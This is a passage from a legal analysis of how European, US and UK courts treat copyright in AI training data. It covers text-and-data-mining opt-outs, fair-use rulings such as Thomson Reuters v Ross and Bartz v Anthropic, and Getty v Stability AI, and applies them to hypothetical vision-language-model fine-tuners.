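The court first accepted that Kneschke could rely on his agency's reservation of rights. *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's press release on the ruling, explains that a photographer who markets pictures through an agency can do this. Freshfields describes the rule as covering anyone with a simple licence who acts with the author's consent. This helps photographers who can't edit the robots.txt of the site that sells their work. It probably doesn't help Jonas Weil with the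 blog that reposted his portrait of Anna Berg, because the blogger has no licence.

The notice nevertheless failed because of its form. The court relied on the explanatory notes to the German law, which say that reservations must be machine-readable so that mining can run automatically. Software must therefore be able to interpret the words well enough to leave the reserved works out, not just capture them, as it can with a robots.txt rule.

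The agency's clause didn't mention text and data mining. The court did not require those words, provided that the clause covered mining when properly interpreted. But software had to be able to interpret it that way, and the court held that Kneschke had not shown that any could in the second half of 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Photographers have a good argument against this result. Recital 18 of the directive, part of its official explanation, lists a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means of reserving rights, so stock agencies had good reason to think their terms would count. In its written submission on the appeal, LAION argued that the recital can't cover every possible wording, and that software must be able to find a restriction, understand it and classify it correctly without risk of error. There were billions of links, too many for people to read the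 terms themselves.

### The same sentence in Amsterdam and Copenhagen

Two other national courts had looked closely at the form of an opt-out before the Hamburg appeal ruling. Open Future describes both cases, neither of which concerned AI training.

In *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, decided in late 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that the directive prescribes no particular technical standard, but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process a reservation. The Hamburg appeal court's test is similar, though that court considered the date of the copying in more detail.

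Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court was much more generous to owners in October 2025. It held that a ban on scraping or data mining in a privacy or data policy could be a valid reservation if the policy was a publicly accessible web page. Any crawler can download such a page, so on this view almost all text published online is machine-readable.

The stock agency's clause would therefore have had a good chance in Copenhagen, an uncertain one in Amsterdam and none in Hamburg for a download made in 2021. A fine-tuner who collects pictures across Europe can't tell from the directive alone which reading will apply. The Danish approach gives the word "machine-readable" very little effect, because a machine can download nearly any notice that people can read online. The Hamburg reading fits the directive better, but it puts more of the burden on website operators who know nothing about crawlers.

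### Can a language model read the terms now?

Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion about a download made in 2025. Under the Hamburg court's approach, a notice that was invalid for a download in 2021 can, unchanged, be valid for a later one because the software has improved.

Understanding the clause is no longer much of an obstacle. A current language model given the agency's terms, and asked whether a script may download pictures for a training set, should have little trouble answering no. Cost isn't much of an excuse either. Lawenda's study of opt-outs covered 3.4 million working sites. Suppose each site's terms run to 5,000 tokens, and a small model reads a million tokens for ten cents:

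$$3.4 \times 10^{6} \times 5{,}000 = 1.7 \times 10^{10} \text{ tokens}, \qquad 17{,}000 \times \$0.10 = \$1{,}700$$

A company assembling a large dataset can afford that, and somebody collecting a few hundred portraits from a dozen sites would pay less than a cent. People who fine-tune VLMs also have a language model available by definition.

Finding the terms is harder, because a script working through a list like LAION-5B requests an image file, and the terms may be on another page, or on another domain if the site stores its pictures with a separate hosting company. The script would have to identify which website the picture belongs to and which of its legal pages applies. The agency's wording in its source code would have been easier to find, but only for software that opened the page as well as the picture.

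It is also unclear how literally to read the terms. The agency banned automated access for any purpose, including indexing. Read strictly, this also excludes search engines, although a business selling pictures presumably wants to appear in search results. A model has to infer whether the agency meant the ban literally. If it misread the terms of only 2% of the 3.4 million sites, it would make 68,000 errors, ignoring some owners' objections and discarding pictures that other owners were happy to share. No court has said how many such errors are acceptable.

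So language models have made many more sentences machine-readable in the legal sense, but not all. Weil's alt text, which ends "Not for AI training", is about as favourable a case as possible. A dataset builder who collects alt text as LAION did would have the objection in the same row as the picture's address, in words that need no legal interpretation. A general ban deep in a site's terms may still not qualify as a machine-readable opt-out.

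Freshfields advises owners to use robots.txt and to state the opt-out expressly, because a court could still reject an ambiguous sentence even if software can read it. It also expects that judges may become stricter about wording as AI training becomes better known. An agency that updates its terms in 2026 has less excuse for mentioning only "bots" than one that drafted them in 2021.

### The appeal to the Federal Court of Justice

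The Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe heard the case on 3 September 2026 (I ZR 281/25). The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, according to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute. He also stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, and that it didn't matter whether anyone later trained a model on it.

Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION's check wasn't data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and each comparison involved only one picture and one text. LAION's lawyer called it a "textbook example", since the comparison produced information about whether the two matched. The German definition favours LAION because it covers the automated analysis of "one or more" works, as translated in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). LAION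 also made the same comparison billions of times, so judging the amount of data by a single comparison is too narrow a view of the process.

The court did not rule that day. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for the decision, so the case was still open in early December. That decision may not settle the case, because German copyright law has to follow the directive, and Koch said his court must refer any open question about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. Koch's court would decide Kneschke's claim after receiving the answer.

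Kneschke has to overcome both exceptions to win. If the Federal Court agrees that LAION was doing scientific research, it can dismiss his appeal without addressing machine-readable notices. That would settle the dispute over his photograph but leave commercial fine-tuners, who can't use the research exception, without guidance on such notices. If the court decides that LAION doesn't qualify as a research organisation, it will be harder to avoid ruling on the form of the notice.

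Neither outcome would necessarily settle whether training a model is data mining. The Hamburg appeal court ruled only on LAION's comparison of pictures and captions, and expressly did not address the later training. Fine-tuning involves much more than that comparison.

### Like Company v Google: an opinion on training itself

The first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice came from Hungary. The news publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, alleging that Google had used the publisher's articles for training and reproduced them in answers. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court, two of them about training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026 (C-250/25).

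Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the training questions. Its press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the publisher was relying on a special right that covers only the "online use" of press publications, which in his view does not include training. The questions were therefore hypothetical. A photographer's ordinary copyright is not limited to online use, so the second reason wouldn't stop Weil from bringing the issue to court. The first might, if he couldn't show that anyone had trained on his pictures.

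Szpunar discussed training anyway, while warning that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, takes the position that using protected works to train a language model involves reproducing them, and he examines the stages before training as well as the training itself. He then concludes that the general exception in Article 4 normally permits those reproductions. (Whether the finished model contains a copy is a separate issue, which arose in Getty Images v Stability AI.)

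He based this conclusion on the wording, context and purpose of the exception. The wording is broad. Training is automated, analyses data in digital form, and extracts what could fairly be described as patterns and correlations. The context now includes the EU AI Act, whose copyright duty refers to reservations under Article 4. Freshfields reads that reference as confirmation that lawmakers expected the exception to cover AI training, and it is hard to see why else they would have told model providers to respect those reservations.

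Szpunar also applied the three-step test, which limits every copyright exception in the EU. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. He found that none of the steps required a narrower reading. The Hamburg appeal court had reached a similar result for LAION's download, but LAION was checking a caption, which is easier to defend as harmless to the photographer than training a competing product.

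Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that in Szpunar's view, developers relying on the exception may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or circumvent technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable reservations. Szpunar named robots.txt as a common method and accepted Google-Extended, the name that site owners use in robots.txt to refuse Google's AI training. He thought a reservation in a site's terms could also be enough, but only if current crawlers reliably understand it. This puts him between the Hamburg and Danish courts. For checking compliance, he pointed owners to the training summaries required by the AI Act, though these don't list individual pictures.

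### Objections to the opinion

A Munich court had already taken a narrower view of the exception in November 2025, in a case that the music collecting society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the headnote published by the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025), section 44b covers copies made while compiling training data but not copies made during training, because those do more than prepare for data mining. An appeal is pending. If this view prevails, a fine-tuner could lawfully assemble a set of scraped pictures but infringe copyright by training on it. The exception would then have little value for AI developers. The court's argument is stronger where a model memorises a work and can reproduce it. A VLM outputs text, so it is more likely to reproduce a photographer's caption than the photograph.

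*The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) criticises the opinion's economics, counting 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, which no competition authority has found to be true. Bargaining power also matters for the opt-out. Under Article 4, an owner who can refuse and then negotiate a fee is in a reasonable position, but without that ability, refusing only keeps their pictures out of a dataset. An individual photographer probably has less bargaining power than a newspaper publisher. A developer would reply that most single photographs are worth very little to a large training set, so a low price, or none, doesn't prove that the market is unfair. That reply is weaker for fine-tuning, where the whole training set may be a few dozen pictures.

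Some also worry that a ruling could go too far in the owners' favour. Before Szpunar gave his opinion, the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned against a rash decision. The Society feared that Europe could end up with a licensing economy in which mostly non-European multinationals sell AI as a service, while creators' consent and fair share of the revenue remain unresolved. Large companies can pay for licences more easily than a small firm fine-tuning an open model.

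The Court of Justice had not ruled by early December 2026, and the opinion does not bind its judges. Cornelißen notes that they often follow the Advocate General. If they follow him here, they will decline to answer the training questions, so the judgment might not address training. A referral from the Federal Court in Kneschke's case could then give the Court of Justice its next opportunity to consider image datasets, although that case is also about the step before training.

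### A university, a start-up and a company facing an opt-out

Suppose a German university scrapes a stock site where Weil sells his pictures, to study how well VLMs learn to recognise musical instruments. The site's robots.txt contains a valid opt-out from AI training. The university can still rely on Article 3, because owners can't opt out of the research exception. It may store the pictures securely so that others can check its results. German law also lets it share them with a defined group of research partners, but it can't post them for anyone to download.

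The university would have a weaker claim to the research exception if it only wanted an app for visitors to its instrument collection, since that is hardly scientific research. It would lose the exception if a company had a decisive influence over it and preferential access to the results. Even for research, its copies must be for data mining. According to Freshfields, the Hamburg appeal court regarded the later use of LAION's dataset for AI training as scientific research too, but that does not make the training data mining. For the training run itself, the university, like a company, depends on courts agreeing with Szpunar.

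A start-up that downloads pictures from LAION's links can't rely on LAION's defence, because each download is a new copy made by a different person. The start-up is commercial, so it needs Article 4 and has to check for reservations in place on the day it downloads. A plain-language notice that did not bind LAION in 2021 may well bind the start-up in 2026. LAION's list includes the image's address, from which the start-up can usually find the robots.txt of the server that hosts the image. If the robots.txt names only GPTBot and CCBot, the start-up can argue that nobody has reserved rights against its own crawler. A sensible start-up would still leave those pictures out, because the owner's wishes are fairly obvious and replacing the pictures costs less than defending a lawsuit.

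Suppose one of the links leads to the blog that reposted Berg's portrait. Weil has refused AI training on his own website, but the start-up's software visits only the blog, which has no opt-out. The exception depends on whether the rightholder has reserved the use, which suggests that Weil's reservation should apply wherever the portrait appears. But the reservation must also take a form that lets mining run automatically, and a crawler visiting the blog has no way of finding Weil's robots.txt. Courts have not settled which consideration takes priority. Weil could also argue that an unauthorised copy is not lawfully accessible, but Szpunar's limit concerns obviously illegal sources, and an ordinary blog with a concert photo doesn't look like one.

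Using an old zip file of LAION pictures wouldn't necessarily let the start-up avoid these checks. Whoever uploaded the file may have had no right to publish the pictures, which makes lawful access doubtful. The start-up also makes new copies when it downloads the file and trains on it, so a court that follows the Hamburg approach could judge an opt-out by what machines could read at that point, rather than in 2021.

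The third fine-tuner is a company that scrapes Weil's own site after its software has received a valid opt-out. Neither exception covers the company, so it needs a licence. Without one, it infringes Weil's copyright when it saves the first picture, even if the training run lasts 19 minutes and it deletes everything afterwards. It could argue, as LAION also did, that the copy is temporary, but a file that the software stores and reads forty times is hard to describe as a passing technical step. Weil can seek an injunction, as Kneschke did, if he can prove the download. If the company did the copying and training outside the EU, he may first have to establish that European copyright law applies to it.

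## Thomson Reuters v Ross: when training is not fair use in the United States

US copyright law has no special exception for data mining, so a developer who copies pictures without a licence has to rely on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, and it ruled against the developer, Ross Intelligence. The start-up had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing search tool. The case was about text, but Ross's training data was much like a VLM fine-tuning set.

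The US Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copied work (creative works get more protection than factual ones)
3. how much of the work the defendant took
4. the effect on the work's market or value

Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character. Changing a work's appearance may not be enough. In 2023 the Supreme Court considered a silkscreen that Andy Warhol had made from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. Warhol's foundation had licensed the silkscreen to a magazine for a story about Prince, and the Court held that this use had substantially the same purpose as the photograph.

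### Questions written from Westlaw's headnotes

Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment, and link each one to the passage it summarises. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, and Ross got around the refusal by using a contractor, LegalEase.

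The court's opinion (Montgomery-Reeves, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, 2026) describes about 25,000 memos written by LegalEase, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. A headnote stating that a tenant may withhold rent when the heating fails could, for example, become "May a tenant withhold rent when the heating fails?" The passage labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore got both the wording of many questions and the right answers from Westlaw.

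The finished tool returned passages from about ten million judgments, which are free of copyright, in response to a lawyer's question. It generated no text of its own, and its users never saw a headnote. But Ross advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms switched.

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed early the next year. Judge Stephanos Bibas first wanted a jury to decide on fair use, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters himself. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes for which the memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the judgment. Bibas compared the three texts, and his ruling covered the 2,243 headnotes for which no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. On appeal, Ross accepted responsibility for what its contractors had copied, which is relevant to anyone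 who fine-tunes a model on labelled data bought from a contractor.

### Whether a summary is original

Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the judgments to qualify for copyright. Thomson Reuters' guidelines gave this argument some support, because they told editors generally to follow the court's language and to use no more than 800 characters where possible.

The court disagreed, because the editors had to choose which point to cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to combine them in a text that made sense by itself. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the conclusion that these decisions show "the requisite minimal 'creative spark'". The court left open whether a headnote that repeats a judgment word for word would also qualify, since none of the 2,243 headnotes repeated one that way.

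Photographers seldom struggle to show originality, because US courts readily find it in their choice of angle, light and moment. The text in an image-text pair is less certain to qualify for copyright. A news agency's two-sentence caption may well be original, but a radiologist's answer "no fracture" is too short to be protected, regardless of the training needed to give it.

### The four factors

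The first fair use factor weighed most heavily against Ross. Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross only turned them into training data. The court accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference, but looked at the purpose of the training. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court called this use "minimally transformative, at best".

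Ross relied on two groups of earlier cases. In the first, courts had allowed Google to scan whole libraries to build a search tool. The Third Circuit replied that searching books serves a different purpose from reading them, and that Google's tool could lead people to buy a book, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. In the second, software companies had copied code because they had no other way to reach the unprotected parts they needed. The court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," and Ross had used headnotes because that was quicker than writing its questions from the millions of free judgments available.

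The second factor slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual.

On the third factor, Ross pointed out that it had used only about 25,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, according to Law360. The court treated each headnote as a complete work and held that Ross had taken more than it needed. Bibas had earlier decided this factor in Ross's favour because its users never saw the headnotes. The change matters for VLMs because their users don't see the training images either.

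The fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross meant its product to replace Westlaw and was competing for the same customers. Ross had argued that nobody buys headnotes separately. At the June hearing, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court compared the headnotes to Disney's film trailers in an earlier case. The trailers had no market of their own either, but they attracted visitors to Disney's website. A site that copied them made Disney's site less valuable. A picture agency could make the same argument about its captions, which help customers find the pictures.

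### The case against the ruling

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court got the merger doctrine wrong and did fair use a disservice. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect a wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea, because protecting the words would in effect give someone ownership of the idea. A lawyer can summarise a point of law accurately in only so many ways, and the law belongs to everyone. If the first company to summarise it owns the summary, later companies have to find a less natural wording.

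This objection to protecting short summaries is strong in general, but weaker for these headnotes because they differed significantly from the judgments. In each case, at least two wordings were evidently possible, the court's and the editor's.

Two law professors criticised the 2025 ruling on other grounds that also bear on the appeal. Goldman (2025), in *Some Comments on Today's Thomson Reuters v. Ross Copyright Ruling*, argued that the second factor should have been critical, because it leaves room to copy fact-like material that only just qualifies for copyright. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, thought Bibas had failed to explain why Ross's copying differed from copying that other courts had allowed. One of Sag's examples is iParadigms, the company behind the plagiarism checker Turnitin, which stored students' complete essays and compared new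 ones with them. Like Ross, it copied whole works for use inside a system, without publishing them.

The appeals court would answer that Turnitin doesn't compete with students' essays. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend almost entirely on how broadly a judge describes the purpose. Westlaw and Ross both fit "helping people find law", but only Ross fits "teaching software to match questions with passages".

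Ross asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. They refused on 2 December 2026, and Ross plans to go to the Supreme Court (Faisal, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court Refuses*, 2026).

### How far the facts match VLM fine-tuning

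Ross trained a model for one narrow task on labelled pairs, as a fine-tuner does. Its memos matched questions with passages, much as image-text pairs match pictures with captions or answers. In both cases, most of the work is a person deciding what belongs together. Ross lost even though its product never reproduced the works it had copied, a condition that some developers argue makes training harmless.

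Other differences favour photographers. A photograph is usually more creative than a headnote, so the second fair use factor should favour the owner. A fine-tuner also copies the whole picture, while Ross mostly turned short texts into questions.

Whether free material is available could also matter. A fine-tuner who needs ordinary street scenes can find plenty in an openly licensed collection such as GPIC. Taking an agency's pictures instead looks like copying for convenience, which the court refused to excuse. Someone who needs pictures of a rare skin disease has a better argument, because there may be no free ones.

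Developers have two good replies. Competition was central to the ruling, and most fine-tuners don't compete with the people whose pictures they use. A VLM also writes new text, which the court stressed that Ross's tool did not do. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says the court emphasised that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expected parties to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026) takes the rightholders' side in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

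The ruling binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Courts in California, where many AI companies are based, do not have to follow it.

### Bartz v Anthropic and Kadrey v Meta

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers within days of each other, in cases about books and large language models.

In Bartz v Anthropic, Judge William Alsup considered each kind of copying separately. He held that training Claude on books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative", and that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was also fair use. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and kept them as a permanent collection, and Alsup held that the later training didn't excuse this. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude's answers copied their books.

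Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated copies, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement covered only past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view of training.

In Kadrey v Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative. Meta too had downloaded from pirate libraries, but Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they were meant for. He ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had produced almost no evidence of harm to their sales. He also wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood a market with competing works, a theory known as market dilution. Alsup had rejected that theory, comparing the authors' complaint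 to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well.

The table shows which side each factor favoured. For Bartz, it covers only the training.

| Factor | Ross, 2025 ruling | Ross, on appeal | Bartz | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Owner | Owner | Developer | Developer |
| Nature of the work | Developer | Developer (slightly) | Owner | Owner |
| Amount | Developer | Owner | Developer | Developer |
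| Market | Owner | Owner | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence |

In all four rulings, the side that won on the second fair use factor lost the case, so the creativity of their pictures alone probably won't help photographers much.

The rulings can be reconciled despite their different outcomes, because Ross's tool did the same job as Westlaw, while a general language model has many uses that a novel doesn't. Fine-tuning a VLM could be ruled fair use or not, but the model's narrow task makes it easier to check whether it competes with the data owner.

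The judges disagree about whether lost licence fees count as market harm. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Alsup and Chhabria refused to, and Chhabria explained that the argument is circular because an owner can always say that the defendant should have paid, so the fourth factor would always favour the owner. The objection is logically sound, but agencies now sell licences for AI training, and a court may find it odd to ignore a market in which some developers are paying.

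Neither San Francisco judge had to rule on images from open web pages. Downloading those images is less blameworthy than using a pirate library, but the fine-tuner still hasn't bought a copy. Under Alsup's approach, keeping the files for other projects after training needs its own justification, so deleting them would be prudent unless a lawsuit is in prospect.

In a May 2025 report that doesn't bind courts, the US Copyright Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. It considered the case for fair use strongest when a model is meant for research, or for a closed system whose task doesn't substitute for the works, and weakest when vast numbers of works are used commercially to produce competing content, especially if the works were accessed illegally. The Office also accepted market dilution as a form of harm, as Chhabria did the following month.

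### The suits over pictures

The main US cases about pictures concern image generators. Three artists brought Andersen v Stability AI in California in January 2023, and the case now also involves Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims go ahead, including the claim that Stability AI had induced others to infringe by distributing its model. He did not rule on fair use at that stage. A later schedule set the trial for April 2027.

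Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI in Delaware in February 2023, alleging that the company had copied more than 12 million photographs along with their captions and metadata. After more than two years of argument over whether Delaware was the right place, Getty dropped the case in August 2025 and filed a new one in California. (Getty also sued in London, where the issues were different.) Leaving Delaware took the case out of a court that would now have to follow Ross.

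Evox, which sells stock photographs of cars, has sued Stability AI and Runway. Without a catalogue of consistently photographed cars like Evox's, a fine-tuner would have to commission similar pictures, which could help Evox show that such pictures have value as training data.

None of these three suits is against a developer for training a VLM. Google comes closest, since its Gemini models accept pictures and answer in text. Illustrators and a photographer are among those suing Google in California, but their claims are mainly about Imagen, its image generator. One likely reason for the gap is that a generator can produce a picture with a mangled Getty watermark, which Getty can show to a judge. A VLM only describes pictures, so Jonas Weil might never find out that somebody trained one on his. Ross supports his legal argument, because Thomson Reuters won without any infringing output, but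 he still has to prove that the developer copied his pictures.

### Two models trained on the same photographs

Suppose an agency sells news photographs with captions written by its staff. A start-up downloads 5,000 captioned photographs from the agency's public pages and fine-tunes a VLM on them. It then sells a service that captions freelancers' pictures so that the freelancers can sell them without an agency.

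This start-up is in much the same position as Ross. Its model's captions serve the same purpose as the agency's, which is to make pictures easy to find and sell. The photographs are creative, and the start-up copied each one in full. Its service helps freelancers compete with the agency, and it could have trained the model on openly licensed pictures instead. The start-up would probably lose in the Third Circuit, and its chances in California would be poor if the agency could show that it had lost customers.

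Its best defence concerns the captions. "Protesters outside the parliament in Budapest, 3 May" is almost pure fact, and there aren't many ways to write it, so the merger doctrine is a serious obstacle for the agency. The claim over the photographs doesn't have this weakness, but the model replaces caption writers rather than photographers. If Weil, a freelance, holds the copyright in some of the pictures, he may find it harder than the agency to show that the service reduces sales of his work.

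Now suppose an engineering firm downloads the same 5,000 pictures because many of them show streets. It discards the captions, has its engineers mark cracks and potholes, and fine-tunes a VLM that city councils can use to identify roads that need repair.

The agency doesn't inspect roads, and nobody will stop buying its news pictures because of the firm's model. The first and fourth factors therefore favour the firm. The use also resembles one the Copyright Office described, a closed system with a non-substitutive task. The second factor favours the agency, but it rarely decides a case, so the firm would probably win in California.

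In the Third Circuit, the firm would have to address whether it needed to copy the agency's pictures. It could have sent out a car with a camera, but it used the pictures because they were cheaper, so the sentence about ease, read literally, would count against it. But the court asked about necessity after finding that Ross had hardly any new purpose. The firm does have a new purpose, so it has a good chance there as well. Its position would be much worse if the agency also sold street pictures labelled for road inspection, because the firm would then have taken the product it needed without paying.

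### Registration and damages

US copyright exists without registration, but registration largely determines whether a lawsuit is worth bringing. The owner of a US work must register it before suing. Owners of foreign works can sue without registering, but both groups need timely registration to claim statutory damages, which are set by law and don't require proof of loss.

Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A court can award as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that the copying was illegal. To claim statutory damages or recover legal fees, the owner of a published photograph must have registered it before the infringement began or within three months of first publication.

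Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 200 of Weil's published concert photographs, and a court rejects its fair-use defence. If Weil registered them in time, the usual minimum is

$$200 \times \$750 = \$150{,}000$$

and the maximum for wilful infringement is $30 million. If he registered too late, he can claim only his actual loss and the company's profits from the infringement. At a licence fee of $20 per picture, for example, the loss is $4,000. He might get more from the profits, but would have to show how they were connected with his pictures, and his lawyer would probably cost more than he could win.

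Registering is fairly cheap. One application, which cost $55 in 2025, can cover up to 750 photographs by the same photographer published in the same calendar year. Agencies that register their pictures together risk getting only one award of statutory damages, because the law treats all parts of a compilation as one work. Registering after the scraping doesn't usually help, even if the company trains on the pictures again, because courts tend to treat later copying of the same kind as part of the original infringement.

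The Bartz settlement paid only for books whose owners had registered them in time. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files, but about 500,000 works qualified after duplicates and books outside the class were removed.

Photographers with smaller claims can go to the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal within the Copyright Office that awards up to $30,000 per case. It can award statutory damages even for works registered late, up to $7,500 per work and $15,000 per case. But the fine-tuner can refuse to take part, and Weil would then have to go to federal court.

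A separate law forbids removing a photographer's name or copyright notice in order to enable or hide infringement. It provides for damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation and doesn't require registration. If a fine-tuner replaced "Photo: Jonas Weil" with a machine-written caption, Weil would have to prove that the fine-tuner knew, or had reason to know, that removing the credit would help infringement. That may be hard, because recaptioning is usually done for other reasons. In Andersen, Orrick dismissed the artists' claims under this law.

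## Getty Images v Stability AI: where training happened, and whether a model is a copy

Getty Images also sued Stability AI in London, in January 2023, over the same image generator, Stable Diffusion. By the time the High Court ruled on 4 November 2025, Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, which mattered most to photographers, because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the UK. The judge, Joanna Smith, still had to decide the narrower question of whether a model trained abroad counts as an illegal copy of the pictures when somebody offers it in Britain. She held that it doesn't, because it stores no pictures. A week later, a court in Munich held that two of OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics.

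### How the training claim fell away

According to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2026), Getty said Stability had trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on 12 million items from Getty's websites, 7.3 million of them copyright works. Stability accepted that pictures with Getty's watermark were in LAION-5B, which it had used for training. Its defence relied on the fact that the training had run in Amazon's data centres in the United States, since UK copyright law covers only copying in the UK.

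Getty replied that its works had passed through British servers. But according to Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026), it conceded at trial that none of Stability's employees had worked on the training from the UK. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. In January 2026 Smith dismissed the abandoned claims because Getty had pursued them as far as closing submissions. The dismissal will probably make it hard for Getty to bring them again. Getty won only a small part of its trade mark claim, over watermarks that early versions of the model had reproduced in some pictures.

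Someone who fine-tunes a VLM on a rented GPU can often choose which country the training happens in. But downloading the pictures is a separate act of copying. If a fine-tuner in Leeds saves Jonas Weil's concert photographs to a laptop and then trains on a server in Virginia, the first copies are made in the UK. Weil would need the download logs or the cloud provider's records to prove it, and Getty's experience suggests getting them before basing a case on where the training happened.

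### "Article" and "infringing copy"

Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in illegal copies made by someone else. Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the defendant must have imported or dealt in an "article" that is an "infringing copy", and must have known or had reason to believe that it was one. Section 27(3) extends "infringing copy" to an imported article if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". The standard example is a pirated DVD pressed abroad, whose importer can be liable even though pressing it did not break UK law.

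Smith rejected Stability's argument that model weights, being intangible, can't be an article. She held that an article can be intangible, and that downloading one into the UK can amount to importing it.

Smith then turned to whether the weights were an infringing copy. The parties agreed that training had involved storing Getty's pictures and that making the weights required repeated exposure to them (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The evidence was also that the finished weights contained none of the pictures. Smith could not see how something that had "never consisted of/stored/contained a copy" could be an infringing copy. Training had altered the weights, but she did not think that was enough to make them one.

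### Getty's counter-argument

The test in section 27(3) is whether making the article in the UK would have infringed copyright. The section doesn't expressly require the article to contain anything in particular. Making Stable Diffusion involved copying Getty's pictures. Getty argues that this would have infringed its copyright if done in the UK, and that the weights are therefore an infringing copy whatever they contain.

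Carpmaels & Ransford think the judge may well have got this wrong. They compare training to making a cake, which includes choosing and mixing the ingredients even though nobody can get them back out afterwards. Their second argument is that the word "also" in section 27(3) introduces an independent definition.

The argument from "also" is weak. The previous subsection says that an article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright, so "also" merely adds imported articles to those made in the UK. The argument from "making" is better. Smith answered that copying the pictures had only coincided with making the model. If an engineer photocopied a manual without permission and built an engine from it, few people would call the engine an infringing copy of the manual. Getty can reply that copying and making are much more closely connected in training, because the software calculates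 each change to the weights from pictures it has stored.

Both readings have awkward practical consequences. On Smith's reading, a company can train on British photographers' work abroad and then sell the model to British customers. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that UK copyright law won't reach such training. On Getty's reading, many commercial models trained abroad on scraped data could become infringing copies of millions of works when they enter the UK, because the UK's data mining exception covers only non-commercial research.

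In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on this point and refused Stability permission to appeal the trade mark findings (Popple and Acton, 2026). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in November 2026, though English appeal judgments often come weeks or months after the hearing. The ruling won't settle whether Stable Diffusion stores any of Getty's pictures, because Getty never claimed that it did.

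### GEMA v OpenAI: lyrics in the weights

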